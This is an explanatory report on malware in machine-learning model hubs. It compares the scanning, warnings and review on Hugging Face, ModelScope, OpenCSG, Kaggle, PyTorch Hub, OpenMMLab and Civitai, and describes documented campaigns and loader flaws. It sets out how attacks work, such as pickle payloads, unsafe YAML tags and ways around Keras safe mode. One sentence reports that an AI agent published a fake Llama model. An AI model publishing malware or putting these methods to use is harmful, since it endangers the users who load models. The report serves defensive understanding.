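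Other companies had found similar problems. ReversingLabs, a security firm, discovered malicious models on the hub with broken pickle files that PickleScan couldn't scan properly. The attacker had put the harmful instructions at the start of the files, so they would run before Python reached the broken part. ReversingLabs also criticised the reliance on a list of dangerous functions, because researchers at another firm, Checkmarx, had found unlisted functions that could run code.

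A list of permitted functions would be stricter, but JFrog argues that it would be so inconvenient that developers would switch it off. JFrog instead recommends that companies remove any model whose scan fails for any reason. Hugging Face is more lenient. According to its documentation, a file whose antivirus scan fails has no badge.

### Malware campaigns in 2026

Outside researchers uncovered the best-documented attacks of 2026, and these cases show which kinds of attack got past Hugging Face's scanners. The scanners may have caught other attacks that went unreported, because a fake model that gets a red label on its first day is unlikely to make the news.

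*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026), written by the people who found the malware, describes a small fake of Alibaba's Qwen2 language model that was uploaded in March. The repository contained no real weights. Its settings file described a model that would need about 300 MB, but the weights file was only 10.2 KB. Loading the model gave the attacker control of the user's machine. The malicious command was in plain text, but in a file format that PyTorch could open and the scanners could not. Every scanner on the page showed "No issue" or "Queued", and users could still download the model. They had downloaded it 108 times by the time Hugging Face removed it, at least three days after the upload. Comparing the weights file's size with the settings would have exposed the fake without analyzing the code.

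A fake OpenAI repository in May appeared to reach far more people. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter. The attacker copied the model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script downloaded a program that stole passwords, browser sessions and cryptocurrency wallets.

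The malicious code was in the script, not the weights, so even a perfect scan of the weights would have missed it. The script also fetched its commands from another website, so the attacker could change the malware without committing anything to the repository, and a scan that runs at each commit can't detect such a change.

The fake became the top trending repository on Hugging Face, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer believes the attacker inflated both numbers. Of the accounts that liked it, 657 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated. The number of victims is therefore unknown and probably much lower than the download count. The ranking still helped the attacker, because top trending repositories attract real users. Hugging Face removed the repository after HiddenLayer reported it. HiddenLayer also found six repositories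 with a nearly identical script that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier.

In both cases, a careful user could have avoided the attack by using only safetensors files and refusing to run scripts. For a time, however, an attacker could put a command in a model's settings file, and Hugging Face's transformers library would run it even if the user had turned custom code off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code* (2026) reports that the security company Pluto Security disclosed this flaw in June.

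Pluto Security also found a second, larger set of Qwen2 fakes, which began to appear in September. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the company's findings. The attacker used seven accounts to publish 31 repositories, most of them posing as small test versions of Qwen2. The most popular one contained no model. The attacker targeted people who run models on servers with powerful graphics processors. If a user allowed custom code, a Python script installed a cryptocurrency miner on their hardware. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

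That repository had 28,412 downloads by 28 October, out of more than 32,000 for the whole campaign. Automated systems can download a file without running it, and Pluto Security warns against treating downloads as infections. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000, which also suggests the number of infected servers was modest.

Protect AI's and JFrog's scanners looked for known malware and dangerous file formats but did not recognise what the Python code did, so both missed these fakes. The same weakness appeared in November, when an AI agent published the fake Llama model and its successor without weights. According to ThreatRoundup, the second model triggered no warning, although Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories the same day. Later that month, Düzgün reported a Windows trojan in GGUF files.

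The campaign continued after the Qwen2 fakes were removed. Hugging Face and ModelScope both deleted accounts linked to the attacker after the first complaints. Within days, the attacker used new accounts to upload another 19 malicious repositories to Hugging Face, the hub with the most scanners. When Antipov's article came out on 31 October, Hugging Face had blocked the most popular fake, but a copy under another account was still available.

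## ModelScope and OpenCSG: large Chinese hubs with no documented scanning

ModelScope and OpenCSG together hold more than 350,000 models. In October 2025, Siddiq and colleagues found no documented malware scanning on either hub, so ModelScope may have needed complaints to find the fake Qwen2 models. After the first complaints, it deleted accounts linked to the attacker, as Hugging Face did.

Alibaba and a committee of the China Computer Federation, a professional society, started ModelScope in November 2022. *Global Value and Practical Exploration of the AI Open Source Ecosystem* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which ModelScope published, describes the hub as neutral and non-profit. But Alibaba has a large role, and the Shanghai government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025) presents ModelScope as Alibaba Cloud's own platform.

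Chen Ran, who had run GitLab's Chinese business, founded the company OpenCSG in October 2023, according to its profile on the website of IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator. Besides its public hub, OpenCSG offers CSGHub, software that lets an organisation run a private model hub on its own servers.

Both hubs have grown quickly. OpenCSG grew from 26,187 models in July 2024 to 192,556 in Siddiq and colleagues' count. ModelScope grew from 70,000 models and 16 million users at the end of June 2025 to 170,000 models and 25 million users in March 2026, according to GMT8 Press' *The Magic Community has seen a user growth of nearly ten million* (2026). The Hangzhou government's *From open-source debate to on-the-ground practice* (2026) calls ModelScope China's largest open-source model community, while OpenCSG, with nearly 3 million users, calls itself the second-largest in the world.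 These claims are hard to reconcile unless one is based on models and the other on users.

### How the block on Hugging Face shaped demand

People in mainland China can't normally reach Hugging Face. In 2023 the company confirmed that the Chinese government had blocked its site, and it called the block "regrettable", according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping*. A Chinese developer who wants a foreign model now needs a copy on a hub or mirror they can reach.

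MindNLP, a language-processing library from China, downloads models from a mirror of Hugging Face by default, according to its *Use mirror to download models and datasets*. Users may therefore never open the Hugging Face page that shows scan results.

The block on Hugging Face is only one reason people use Chinese hubs. Dai and colleagues surveyed ModelScope's users and kept about 10,000 responses. Respondents could give several reasons for choosing Chinese communities. Application features were named by 54%, and ease of use for beginners by almost as many. About 44% appear to have named "network environment", judging by the chart. Because all the respondents already used ModelScope, the survey probably understates how many people would prefer Hugging Face if they could reach it.

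### What Chinese law requires of a hub

Chinese rules on online services deal mainly with who publishes something and what an AI system generates. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires services that let users publish information to collect their real identities and turn away anyone who refuses. This helps the authorities trace an attacker but helps downloaders much less, because the public page shows the publisher's account name and not their real identity.

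The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect in August 2023, apply to anyone who offers generated text, images, audio or video to the public in China. Providers must keep illegal content out of the results, and services that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The Measures exempt organisations that develop the technology without offering it to the public. It is unclear how far the Measures bind a hub that only distributes weights, because the hub generates nothing itself. They fit online demonstrations better, such as ModelScope's roughly 30,000 "Studios", where visitors can try a model in the cloud.

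Labelling rules followed in September 2025. Services must put a visible label on AI-generated content that could mislead people and a hidden one in the file's metadata. Platforms that spread content must check for these labels, and app stores must ask developers whether their apps generate such content. The labels cover a model's output and give no information about code in the model's files.

Of these rules, only the Cybersecurity Law deals with malware. It forbids people to put malicious programs in software they supply or electronic information they send. If a software download service learns that a user has done so, it must stop supplying the item, remove it, keep records and report it. The law also requires network operators to guard against viruses, but only in general terms, and it does not specifically require hubs to inspect model files before publishing them. It predates the large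 model hubs, and it is unclear whether a repository of weights and scripts counts as application software.

A hub that waits for complaints and then deletes the accounts could therefore plausibly argue that it has met the law's specific duty on malware. ModelScope's handling of the fake Qwen2 models is consistent with that reading, but it doesn't prove that ModelScope wasn't running a scanner.

### What the two hubs document

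ModelScope's account of its own safety work reflects the same priorities as the law. Dai and colleagues' chapter on safety describes tools for testing how a model behaves and "guardrail" models that filter its inputs or outputs, but it does not mention scanning uploaded files. The chapter relies heavily on the argument that open models are safer because many people can examine them.

One of its examples also shows a drawback of that approach, which is that public scrutiny may find a flaw only after people have been using the software. Many people had already adopted OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, when users found that unverified plugins could introduce malicious commands. The developers then strengthened the agent's defences.

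OpenCSG's documentation also focuses on content. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, lists text and image moderation in its description of OpenCSG's server software. A December 2025 release added what OpenCSG calls model safety evaluation, which tests a model's behaviour with a collection of online comments. Neither feature scans files for malware. OpenCSG may still do so without documenting it, since the *ShadowPickle* paper names it as a user of the Gentel scanner.

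Even if OpenCSG put warnings on its model pages, many users would miss them. OpenCSG's *下载模型* ("Downloading models") lists four ways to download a model: Git, a button on the website, a command-line tool and a Python library. Only the button requires a visit to the website.

Siddiq and colleagues compared the safeguards on five hubs as of October 2025. They read each hub's documentation and, where they could, checked the published source code and developers' discussions to see whether each safeguard was in place.

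| Hub | Malware scanning | Warnings to users |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Several scanners | Banners and file badges |
| ModelScope | None documented | About custom code, only after download |
| OpenCSG | None documented | None documented |
| OpenMMLab | None documented; people review contributions | None documented |
| PyTorch Hub | None documented | A prompt before code runs |

None of the five comprehensively isolated custom code from the rest of the user's computer.

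The evidence on ModelScope is weaker than the table suggests. The researchers cite the GitHub page of ModelScope's Python library, which people use to load models, as their source for the lack of scanning. That page might not mention a scanner that runs on the hub's own servers. For OpenCSG, they cite the company's documentation centre, which is more likely to mention a scanner if there is one.

ModelScope's main documented protection is the trust_remote_code option and its warning, so it matters whether users understand the option. Siddiq and colleagues read 612 discussions about it and its PyTorch Hub counterpart on GitHub, Stack Overflow and Hugging Face's forum. Many developers thought the option only let the library read a model's metadata, when it actually lets the repository's code run. Others confused it with choosing a model version. Many wanted the quickest fix for a practical problem,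 such as a model that would not load. The sample contains no Chinese forums, so ModelScope's users may understand the option better or worse.

### Searching the custom code

Siddiq and colleagues tried to measure how much dangerous code each hub's repositories contain. They began with the 15 hubs that Zhao and colleagues had listed and kept the five that were open to the public, let outsiders list all their repositories, worked with standard loading commands, and allowed custom code to run during loading.

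The researchers then narrowed the material in three steps:

1. They selected repositories with a "custom_code" tag or with Python files whose names the loading libraries recognise. This gave a small minority of the repositories on the three big hubs and every one on PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab.
2. They collected all 128,487 Python files from those repositories.
3. Starting from the files that a library opens first, they traced which functions call which others and discarded any code that loading a model would never reach. That left 67,009 files.

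The third step matters because repositories often contain old training scripts and other leftover files, and a flaw in a script that nobody runs poses little danger to someone loading the model. But the tracing can miss code that a program assembles only while running, so the researchers treat their results as a lower bound.

They checked the remaining files with four tools. Bandit looks for risky coding practices in Python. Semgrep does something similar in many languages, using patterns that users can write themselves. CodeQL turns a program into a database and can trace data from one part of the program to another. YARA searches for text and byte sequences associated with known malware, and the researchers gave it 7,657 rules. The table shows how many repositories each tool flagged.

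| Hub | With custom code | Bandit | Semgrep | CodeQL | YARA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 36,697 | 2,824 (7.70%) | 1,691 (4.60%) | 1,894 (5.16%) | 2,562 (6.98%) |
| ModelScope | 3,193 | 215 (6.73%) | 509 (15.94%) | 161 (5.04%) | 200 (6.26%) |
| OpenCSG | 6,165 | 1,968 (31.92%) | 280 (4.54%) | 31 (0.50%) | 24 (0.39%) |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 12 (75.00%) | 2 (12.50%) | 0 | 12 (75.00%) |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 12 (46.15%) | 10 (38.46%) | 0 | 3 (11.53%) |

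The ranking of the three big hubs depends on the tool, and each hub comes out worst on at least one. Bandit puts OpenCSG far above the others and ModelScope lowest. Semgrep puts ModelScope highest and OpenCSG lowest. CodeQL and YARA both put Hugging Face highest, slightly above ModelScope.

The hubs' ranking can also depend on how one tool's findings are counted. Bandit flagged the smallest share of repositories on ModelScope, but the published percentages imply about 20,700 separate findings there. That is an average of 96 per flagged repository, compared with about 34 on Hugging Face and 10 on OpenCSG. Averaged over all repositories with custom code, ModelScope also ranks highest, with 6.5 findings per repository, compared with 3.1 on OpenCSG and 2.6 on Hugging Face.

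The hubs also hold different kinds of models. Text generators make up 64.4% of the custom-code models on Hugging Face but about 21.8% on OpenCSG, where 15.1% handle speech. Many of those on ModelScope serve scientific and other specialist fields. Programmers in different fields write code differently, so some of the differences between hubs may come from the subject matter. The two small hubs have so few repositories that adding or removing one would change their percentages by several points.

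### What the tools flagged

Very little of this is malware. Each tool's most common finding was the same on all three big hubs, and none of these findings is a sign of an attack.

| Tool | Most common finding | Hugging Face | ModelScope | OpenCSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandit | An "assert" statement | 78% | 82% | 73% |
| Semgrep | NumPy inside PyTorch code | 42% | 43% | 29% |
| CodeQL | Possible timing attack on a secret | 98% | 99% | 96% |
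| YARA | JT 3D Visualization file format | 83% | 86% | 61% |

An assert statement stops a program if a condition is false, for example if a block of numbers has the wrong shape. Bandit flags assert statements because Python can skip them when it runs in a faster mode, which makes them a poor safeguard. Model code contains many of them for ordinary reasons.

Semgrep's most frequent finding is code that mixes NumPy with another numerical library, which mainly affects speed and compatibility. Siddiq and colleagues describe the Semgrep results as concentrated in security-critical problems. Their breakdown by type of weakness seems to leave out the NumPy findings, since its percentages add up only without them. Most of the remaining findings concern pickle, which is a security risk if an attacker controls the file, but the rule also flags legitimate code that loads its own pickle files.

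CodeQL's timing warning refers to a known way of stealing a password. If a program compares a guess with the real password one character at a time, the time it takes can reveal how much of the guess was right. Code that loads a model rarely checks passwords, so the warning is probably triggered by the word "token", which means a secret access key in security and a piece of text in language models. The same ambiguity affects Bandit, which can report a hard-coded password when a programmer assigns text to a variable with "token" in its name. Hard-coded passwords were Bandit's second most common category on all three hubs.

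JT is a format for engineering drawings, so a match with it is not evidence of malware. The next most common YARA findings on Hugging Face and ModelScope were references to VirtualBox and QEMU, programs that simulate a computer inside another one. Malware sometimes checks for them to avoid running while a security researcher is watching, but a harmless script can mention them too. The paper's conclusion refers to the matches as malicious code, although its results section says they do not confirm malicious behaviour.

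The YARA figures for OpenCSG are also odd. The 24 flagged repositories account for about 7,500 matches, an average of more than 300 each. A few unusually large repositories or a counting error by the researchers could explain that.

The less common findings include 35 places on OpenCSG and 12 on ModelScope where, according to Bandit, code starts another program through the operating system's command line. An attacker who controlled the command could exploit this. On PyTorch Hub, this kind of weakness was the largest category, with 42 findings. Semgrep also found 494 uses of eval, the Python function that runs text as code, on Hugging Face and 86 on ModelScope. These functions are useful to attackers, but many honest programmers use them too.

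The researchers also ran ClamAV and the model scanners PickleScan, ModelScan and ModelAudit on the repositories, and none of them found anything in the code that runs during loading. This is weak evidence that the code is safe, because these tools mostly examine model files instead of Python scripts. The study shows that careless code is common on all the hubs. It cannot show that malware is more common on the Chinese hubs than on Hugging Face, and it counted no confirmed attacks on any of them.

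### OpenCSG's copies from elsewhere

The study's monthly counts suggest that many of OpenCSG's repositories came from elsewhere. The hub gained 1,013 repositories with custom code in June 2024, four in July, 3,863 in August and three in September. June and August account for 79% of all its repositories with custom code. Individual uploaders are unlikely to produce that pattern. On Hugging Face, the number rose steadily, with peaks when popular models were released.

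Siddiq and colleagues attribute the surge to version 0.7.0 of OpenCSG's software, which they say made it possible to copy thousands of outside repositories automatically. But OpenCSG's *ReleaseNote v0.7* describes the feature as a way for people who had installed the open-source version of the software to copy models from OpenCSG's public hub, which moves models out of the hub rather than into it.

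Bulk copying into the hub is still the best explanation for the jump. A GitHub activity log shows that OpenCSG's programmers were writing code to handle "mirror" repositories in about May 2024, shortly before the first surge. Bandit also found 983 places in OpenCSG's custom code that download from Hugging Face without pinning a version, so some of the code was probably written for use with Hugging Face. But the study does not match repositories across hubs, and the number of copies and their origin remain unknown.

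Such copies probably do not include Hugging Face's warnings, which appear as badges and banners on its website. A copy made with Git contains only the repository's files and their history, so a second hub would have to request the scan results separately or scan the files again. OpenCSG's *Multi-Source Synchronization* lists the features of its current copying tool, including resumed downloads, an integrity check, version records and an audit trail, but it does not list scan results. The integrity check confirms that a copy is complete, so a malicious file copied in full would pass.

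A model may then be copied again, from OpenCSG's public hub to a company's private CSGHub installation. An administrator of the installation can pull the model, and until then ordinary users can see only its description and list of files, according to OpenCSG's *Using Multi-Source Synchronization*. The administrator could inspect each model before employees use it, but an employee may also load a model that has been copied twice since leaving the page where Hugging Face displayed a warning.

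OpenCSG says its July 2026 release added login credentials for copying, better handling of failed transfers and a progress display. These changes make copying more reliable, which makes it more important for someone to check the files.

Removal has the same problem as warnings. If Hugging Face deletes a malicious repository after OpenCSG has copied it, the copy will stay online until someone at OpenCSG notices or a synchronisation tool deletes it. The harmful file would then be on a hub with weaker documented safeguards. This would not be displacement, because the attacker would not have chosen that hub or even needed to know about it, but a downloader would face the same file.

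### Flaws in ModelScope's own software

ModelScope users often load models with the hub's Python library, also called modelscope. A flaw in that library could let an attacker run code on a user's computer with a model that contains no pickle and looks harmless.

One flaw affected every version of the library from 1.0.0 to 1.28.0. According to the security company Aikido, an attacker could abuse the setting that selects a model's version to make the library run code through a plugin. Version 1.28.1 fixed this by adding the trust_remote_code option to the affected loading function and leaving it off by default.

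Configuration files have caused more than one vulnerability in ModelScope's library. GitLab's *CVE-2025-51427* (2026) describes a flaw in version 1.25.0 that let an attacker run their own Python module by naming it in a configuration file. Snyk's *Arbitrary Code Execution Affecting modelscope package, versions [,1.27.0)* (2026) lists all versions before 1.27.0 as vulnerable and notes that a working demonstration exists. ModelScope had released much newer versions by the time GitLab and Snyk published these notices in May and June 2026, so the risk was mainly to people with old installations.

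OSV's *CVE-2026-84202* (2026) describes a more pressing flaw, with a severity score of 8.7 out of 10. OSV, a public database of software flaws, published the entry on 1 September 2026 and lists every version up to 1.40.0 as affected. ModelScope (2026) had released version 1.39.0 only five weeks earlier, so people with up-to-date software were also at risk.

It works much like an attack on pickle. Many model repositories keep their settings in YAML, a plain-text notation. ModelScope read these files with an unsafe loader that obeys special tags, and some of those tags tell Python to create an object or call a function. The attack goes as follows:

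1. The attacker publishes a repository whose settings file contains such a tag, with a harmful command as its argument.
2. A user asks the library to load the model.
3. The library reads the settings file, comes to the tag and carries out the command.

The attack would work even if the weights were in safetensors. A pickle scanner on the hub would probably miss it, because the command is in a text file. A scanner could catch it by searching YAML files for the dangerous tags, and the library can prevent it by using YAML's safe loader, which doesn't build arbitrary objects.

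ModelScope's other tools have had similar problems. *ModelScope ms-swift Unserialization RCE Vulnerability Analysis* describes a critical flaw in versions up to 2.6.1 of ms-swift, ModelScope's toolkit for training models. This flaw, too, came from rebuilding objects from an untrusted file.

These reports do not show that ModelScope's software is less secure than Hugging Face's. Hugging Face's transformers library also had a flaw that let a settings file run code, and the number of published flaws depends partly on how hard researchers look. But ModelScope users have fewer documented protections if the library fails. Hugging Face's scanners might flag a malicious repository before the user loads it, while ModelScope's documented warning comes only after the files are on the user's computer.

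## Kaggle, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab: isolation, user consent and human review

Kaggle, PyTorch Hub and OpenMMLab, like ModelScope and OpenCSG, have no documented malware scanning, but each of the three gives users some other protection. People can run Kaggle's models on Kaggle's computers instead of their own. PyTorch prompts users to confirm that they trust a PyTorch Hub repository before running its code. OpenMMLab's maintainers review every contribution before accepting it.

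### Five hubs compared

In August 2025, Digregorio and colleagues checked the documentation of five model hubs for protections against models that run harmful code when loaded. They chose hubs that were popular in a 2022 survey of data scientists.

| Hub | Stores the models itself | Main format | Documented security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Yes | No set format | Malware, pickle and secret scanning; outside scanners |
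| Kaggle | Yes | No set format | None; relies on isolated notebooks and standard formats |
| PyTorch Hub | No | No set format | None; runs Python code from repositories |
| TensorFlow Hub | Yes | SavedModel | None |
| Keras Hub | Yes | .keras | None |

The comparison is harsh on Kaggle because it covers only models that people load on their own machines. It also leaves out PyTorch Hub's trust prompt, which Siddiq and colleagues count as a protection. TensorFlow Hub is no longer really a separate hub, since Kaggle absorbed it in 2023.

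### Running a model on Kaggle's computers

Kaggle's users do much of their work in notebooks, which are web pages that run code on Kaggle's machines. To try a model, the user opens a new notebook from the model's page, pastes in the sample code and attaches the model (Martins, 2023, *TensorFlow Hub ❤️ Kaggle*).

Any command hidden in the model runs on Kaggle's machine, so it can't reach the passwords in the user's browser or the documents on their laptop. A cryptocurrency miner would use Kaggle's processors instead of the user's. But the command could read anything the user has brought into the notebook, such as a private dataset or an access key for another service. If the notebook can connect to the internet, the command could also send that data to the attacker.

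Isolation doesn't reveal which models are malicious, either. A scanner that catches a bad file lets the hub warn every later visitor, but if an attack achieves nothing inside a notebook, probably nobody notices and the file stays on the hub.

The protection ends when the user downloads the file, and anyone who wants to build a model into a product eventually has to take it out of the notebook. Martins gives the example of a model that recognises the songs of more than 10,000 bird species and can be loaded from its Kaggle address with a single line of code. If a user ran the same line on a laptop, any hidden code in the model would run with that user's own privileges.

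Kaggle could protect these users by scanning uploads, but it does not appear to have announced any scanning since Digregorio and colleagues checked.

### Standard formats

Kaggle's other safeguard is that its models come in standard formats, but these can still be unsafe. Digregorio and colleagues examined the five most popular frameworks, which are toolkits for building models, and found that each has at least one officially documented way of saving a model that lets the file run code.

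| Framework | Can carry code | More restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Keras | Older HDF5 files; .keras files with safe mode off | .keras files with safe mode on; weights only |
| TensorFlow | SavedModel | Checkpoints, which hold only weights |
| PyTorch | Unrestricted pickle | Restricted pickle |
| scikit-learn | Pickle and two similar formats | Skops; ONNX |
| XGBoost | Pickle | JSON |

The restricted methods are less convenient. A file with only weights needs model code from somewhere else, and ONNX supports a limited set of operations. XGBoost's JSON files leave out settings that a user needs to continue training.

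A hub could prevent the easiest attacks by accepting only the restricted methods. Kaggle accepts models from any framework, according to Constellation Research's *Kaggle launches Kaggle Models* (2024), so its reliance on standard formats prevents few attacks.

### How TensorFlow Hub became part of Kaggle

TensorFlow Hub was still a gated hub in 2022. Google made the hub's more than 2,300 models available on Kaggle in March 2023. From 15 November that year, links to TensorFlow Hub led to Kaggle, according to the project's description on Ecosyste.ms. Users didn't have to change their programs, because TensorFlow's Python library fetched the models from Kaggle automatically.

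Kaggle was selective about publishers at first. They had to apply for early access by email, according to TensorFlow's *Publishing Process*. In January 2024 Kaggle opened publishing to its whole community. Constellation Research reported that publishers would have to document each variation of a model, a stricter policy than Hugging Face's, which makes model cards optional. But publishers can upload models that nobody has verified. Old links to a gated hub now led to an open one, although users could still choose models from Google's own account.

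The choice of publisher matters because TensorFlow Hub's format, SavedModel, can carry an attack. It stores a model as a graph of operations that TensorFlow runs, and TensorFlow's developers describe the format as insecure for untrusted models. Digregorio and colleagues cite an attack called TensorAbuse, in which a model uses ordinary TensorFlow functions to read files and send messages over the network while it runs.

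Keras Hub, a collection of ready-made models for the Keras framework, relies on the .keras format. Users can also publish their own Keras models, and Google's *Publish your Keras models on Kaggle and Hugging Face* presents the two hubs as alternatives. Neither Kaggle nor Keras Hub has a documented scanner, so a downloader's main protection there is Keras itself.

### Three ways around Keras's safe mode

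A .keras file is a ZIP archive with a JSON description that names the Python class for each layer of the model. Lambda layers can contain functions, which Keras's safe_mode setting is meant to block by default. Digregorio and colleagues found three ways to bypass this setting.

An attacker could also run code without a Lambda layer. If a layer's name referred to an ordinary Python function, Keras made no further checks. An attacker could name subprocess.run, a function that starts other programs, and supply the command in the part of the file that describes how layers connect. Keras then ran the command while building the model. Version 3.9 fixed this by restricting imports to a list of trusted modules, most of them Keras's own.

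The researchers got past that fix by using Keras's own functions. A Lambda layer can refer to an existing function by name instead of containing one, and one of Keras's internal functions turns safe mode off. Their file called that function during loading, then used other internal functions, including the one that loads models, to run arbitrary code. A JFrog researcher independently reported a related attack that downloads files. The Keras developers then tightened the checks on imported objects and blocked several internal functions by name.

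The remaining flaw took no skill to exploit. Keras still opens models in its older HDF5 format, but it never passed the safe_mode setting to the code that reads them. A user could turn on safe mode, load an HDF5 file with a malicious Lambda layer, and get no warning that the setting had no effect.

Google's security team had lost confidence in safe mode after the attack through Keras's own functions, and it marked the HDF5 report "Won't Fix (Infeasible)". The team added that the Keras developers might disagree. The developers did disagree, and version 3.11.3 also applies safe mode to HDF5 files.

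The two replies are compatible. The Keras developers were right to fix known flaws, because doing so makes attacks harder. The security team doubted that anyone could find all the flaws and compared loading an untrusted model to running untrusted code.

The public record of flaws had made Keras look safer than it was. Before this research, the official database listed no flaws in the .keras format or safe mode. But Keras's developers had quietly fixed a related weakness in January 2025. Someone had reported it to a bug bounty site 11 months earlier, and the site appears to have rejected the report.

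Digregorio and colleagues conclude that a format's safety depends on how much it can express. A .keras file can refer to so many Python objects that the loader has to block every way of misusing them, so a hub that accepts .keras files should still scan them. A hub that accepted only safetensors files could reasonably skip scanning the weights, because those files can't refer to Python objects at all.

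### What happens when a user loads a model from PyTorch Hub

PyTorch Hub doesn't store models. To publish one, a researcher adds a script called hubconf.py to a GitHub repository. The repository doesn't have to be on PyTorch's official list. PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) and PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub* show what the command does:

1. It splits the address that the user typed into an owner, a repository and a version. If the user gave no version, it takes the repository's main branch.
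2. It checks whether the repository is already trusted. If not, it asks the user, and it stops unless the answer is "y" or "yes".
3. It looks for a copy from an earlier load. If there is none, it checks with GitHub that the version belongs to this repository and not to somebody else's copy of it. Then it downloads and unpacks the repository.
4. It runs hubconf.py. Any malicious code in the script can act from this point on.
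5. It calls the function in hubconf.py that has the model's name. This function builds the model and often downloads the weights, which may be on another website.

The prompt shows the owner and repository names and the question "Do you trust this repository". To answer well, the user has to judge, without help from the prompt, whether the author is honest, whether someone has hijacked the account, and whether the code is harmless. A careful user can read the code on GitHub first, which is much easier than inspecting a pickle file. Reading it in a browser is safer than using PyTorch's commands for listing a repository's models and displaying their instructions, because those commands also run hubconf.py.

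When a user agrees to trust a repository, PyTorch saves the repository's name without the version, so it runs later versions without prompting again. An attacker who takes over a trusted account can therefore target people who approved the repository when it was harmless. The saved copy of the repository gives some protection, since PyTorch keeps using it until the user requests a fresh download or another version. PyTorch never prompts for repositories from four GitHub accounts, including its own and Meta's research account.

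The weights can be dangerous even if the script is harmless. PyTorch's helper function for downloading weights opens them as unrestricted pickle by default and doesn't check their hash. Somebody who breaks into the website that hosts an honest author's weights could use this weakness to attack everyone who loads the model. A malicious author doesn't need it, because their script is already running.

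### The prompt that few users saw

PyTorch's developers added the trust setting in version 1.12, after someone pointed out that the load command assumed users trusted the repository. PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement* describes the original default, which printed a warning and then ran the code anyway.

PyTorch's developers planned to make the prompt the default in version 2.0 but did so only in version 2.11, in March 2026, according to PyTorch's release notes. When Siddiq and colleagues listed the prompt among PyTorch Hub's protections in October 2025, users still had to turn it on.

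Some users still won't see the prompt. To avoid inconveniencing people, PyTorch trusts any version of a repository that is already on the user's computer. Someone who loaded a malicious repository in 2025, with only a warning, can load it again today without a prompt. An automated program has nobody to answer the prompt, so its developer has to set trust_repo=True, which skips it. Anyone who copies that line from a tutorial also skips the prompt.

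Nobody seems to have measured how people respond to the prompt. Siddiq and colleagues studied what developers think about such settings, but none of the 23 discussions they collected from PyTorch Hub's forum were relevant.

### Human review at OpenMMLab

OpenMMLab is a family of open-source toolkits for computer vision, with models for tasks such as finding objects in a picture. Contributors submit changes as pull requests, and a maintainer reviews each one before it becomes part of the project. Siddiq and colleagues call this a "verify-first" approach, in contrast to hubs that let anyone publish.

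In human review, someone who knows the project looks at the code before the public can load it. A maintainer can ask why an object detector needs to open a network connection, which a scanner that only inspects model files would miss. Review also covers later changes, while a PyTorch Hub user who has approved a repository may never look at it again. To get malicious code through review, an attacker has to deceive a maintainer or take over a maintainer's account.

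But maintainers can miss things, and OpenMMLab has no documented scanner as a second check. Review also doesn't remove all careless code. One of Siddiq and colleagues' tools flagged 12 of the 16 repositories, mostly for minor issues. Weights are even harder to review, because a person can read a Python script but learns almost nothing from looking at a file of numbers. If that file is a pickle, it can also contain harmful instructions.

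The main drawback of review is the time it takes. OpenMMLab had only 16 repositories, none of them created between October 2022 and September 2025. Review may not be the only reason, because PyTorch Hub's official list gained none in that period either, and many researchers probably preferred Hugging Face. The repository count also understates the size of the catalogue. Zhao and colleagues counted more than 1,700 OpenMMLab models in 2024, so many models must share the same reviewed code.

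Hugging Face could not review everything this way, because users add thousands of models a day. Reviewing only the repositories with custom code would be more realistic. In April 2025, the busiest month in Siddiq and colleagues' data, users created 4,898 such repositories. At an hour each, reviewing them would take about 30 full-time reviewers, and checking every later change to the code would add to the work.

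## Civitai: from pickled image checkpoints to scanned safetensors files

OpenMMLab's maintainers have to review Python code because their models depend on it, but most models on Civitai come without any. The download is usually a file of weights, and the user's image program already contains the code to run it. A safer file format therefore removes more of the danger on Civitai than on a hub where many repositories include scripts.

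Civitai grew out of hobbyists sharing image models with each other. In August 2022 Stability AI released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that could run on a home computer. Hobbyists trained it further on pictures in a style they liked, saved the new weights as a checkpoint, and posted the file for others to use. One collection on Hugging Face includes Cyberpunk Anime Diffusion, GTA5 Artwork Diffusion and Dungeons and Diffusion, mostly in files of two to four gigabytes.

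Justin Maier founded Civitai as a repository for such checkpoints, and it reached 100,000 users within months, according to *What is Civitai?* from the startup directory NeuronFeed. Civitai's public code repository was created on 11 October 2022, according to Ecosyste.ms, and the site launched that November.

### The trouble with .ckpt files

A .ckpt file is normally a pickle, so opening one can run whatever code its author put inside. Image hobbyists had trouble judging that risk because they downloaded many checkpoints, often from people they knew only by a username.

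The danger of pickle files was already well known. PickleScan's download page on PyPI lists talks and articles about pickle attacks going back to 2011, including five from 2022. One of those five is by Yannic Kilcher, whose Hugging Face account also has a demonstration called "totally-harmless-model" that calls Python's eval function when opened.

Harmless checkpoints could also look suspicious. In the Hugging Face collection, the file for a model called 3DKX imports four routine functions and classes for rebuilding blocks of numbers. The Cyberpunk Anime Diffusion file imports a fifth item, from PyTorch Lightning, a toolkit for training models. That item normally saves checkpoints during training, and its settings probably ended up in the file by accident. Hugging Face put a "How to fix it?" link beside this file, but 3DKX has only a link explaining what a pickle import is. A scanner that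 allowed only the four routine imports would have rejected Cyberpunk Anime Diffusion, even though the extra import was harmless.

### When Civitai began scanning

Civitai was scanning files by 15 January 2023, about two months after its launch. A record of Civitai's data that someone saved on Hugging Face shows scans of two files for Realistic Vision, a popular Stable Diffusion model. Civitai scanned the safetensors file, labelled "SafeTensor", on 15 January and the pickled file, labelled "PickleTensor", the next day.

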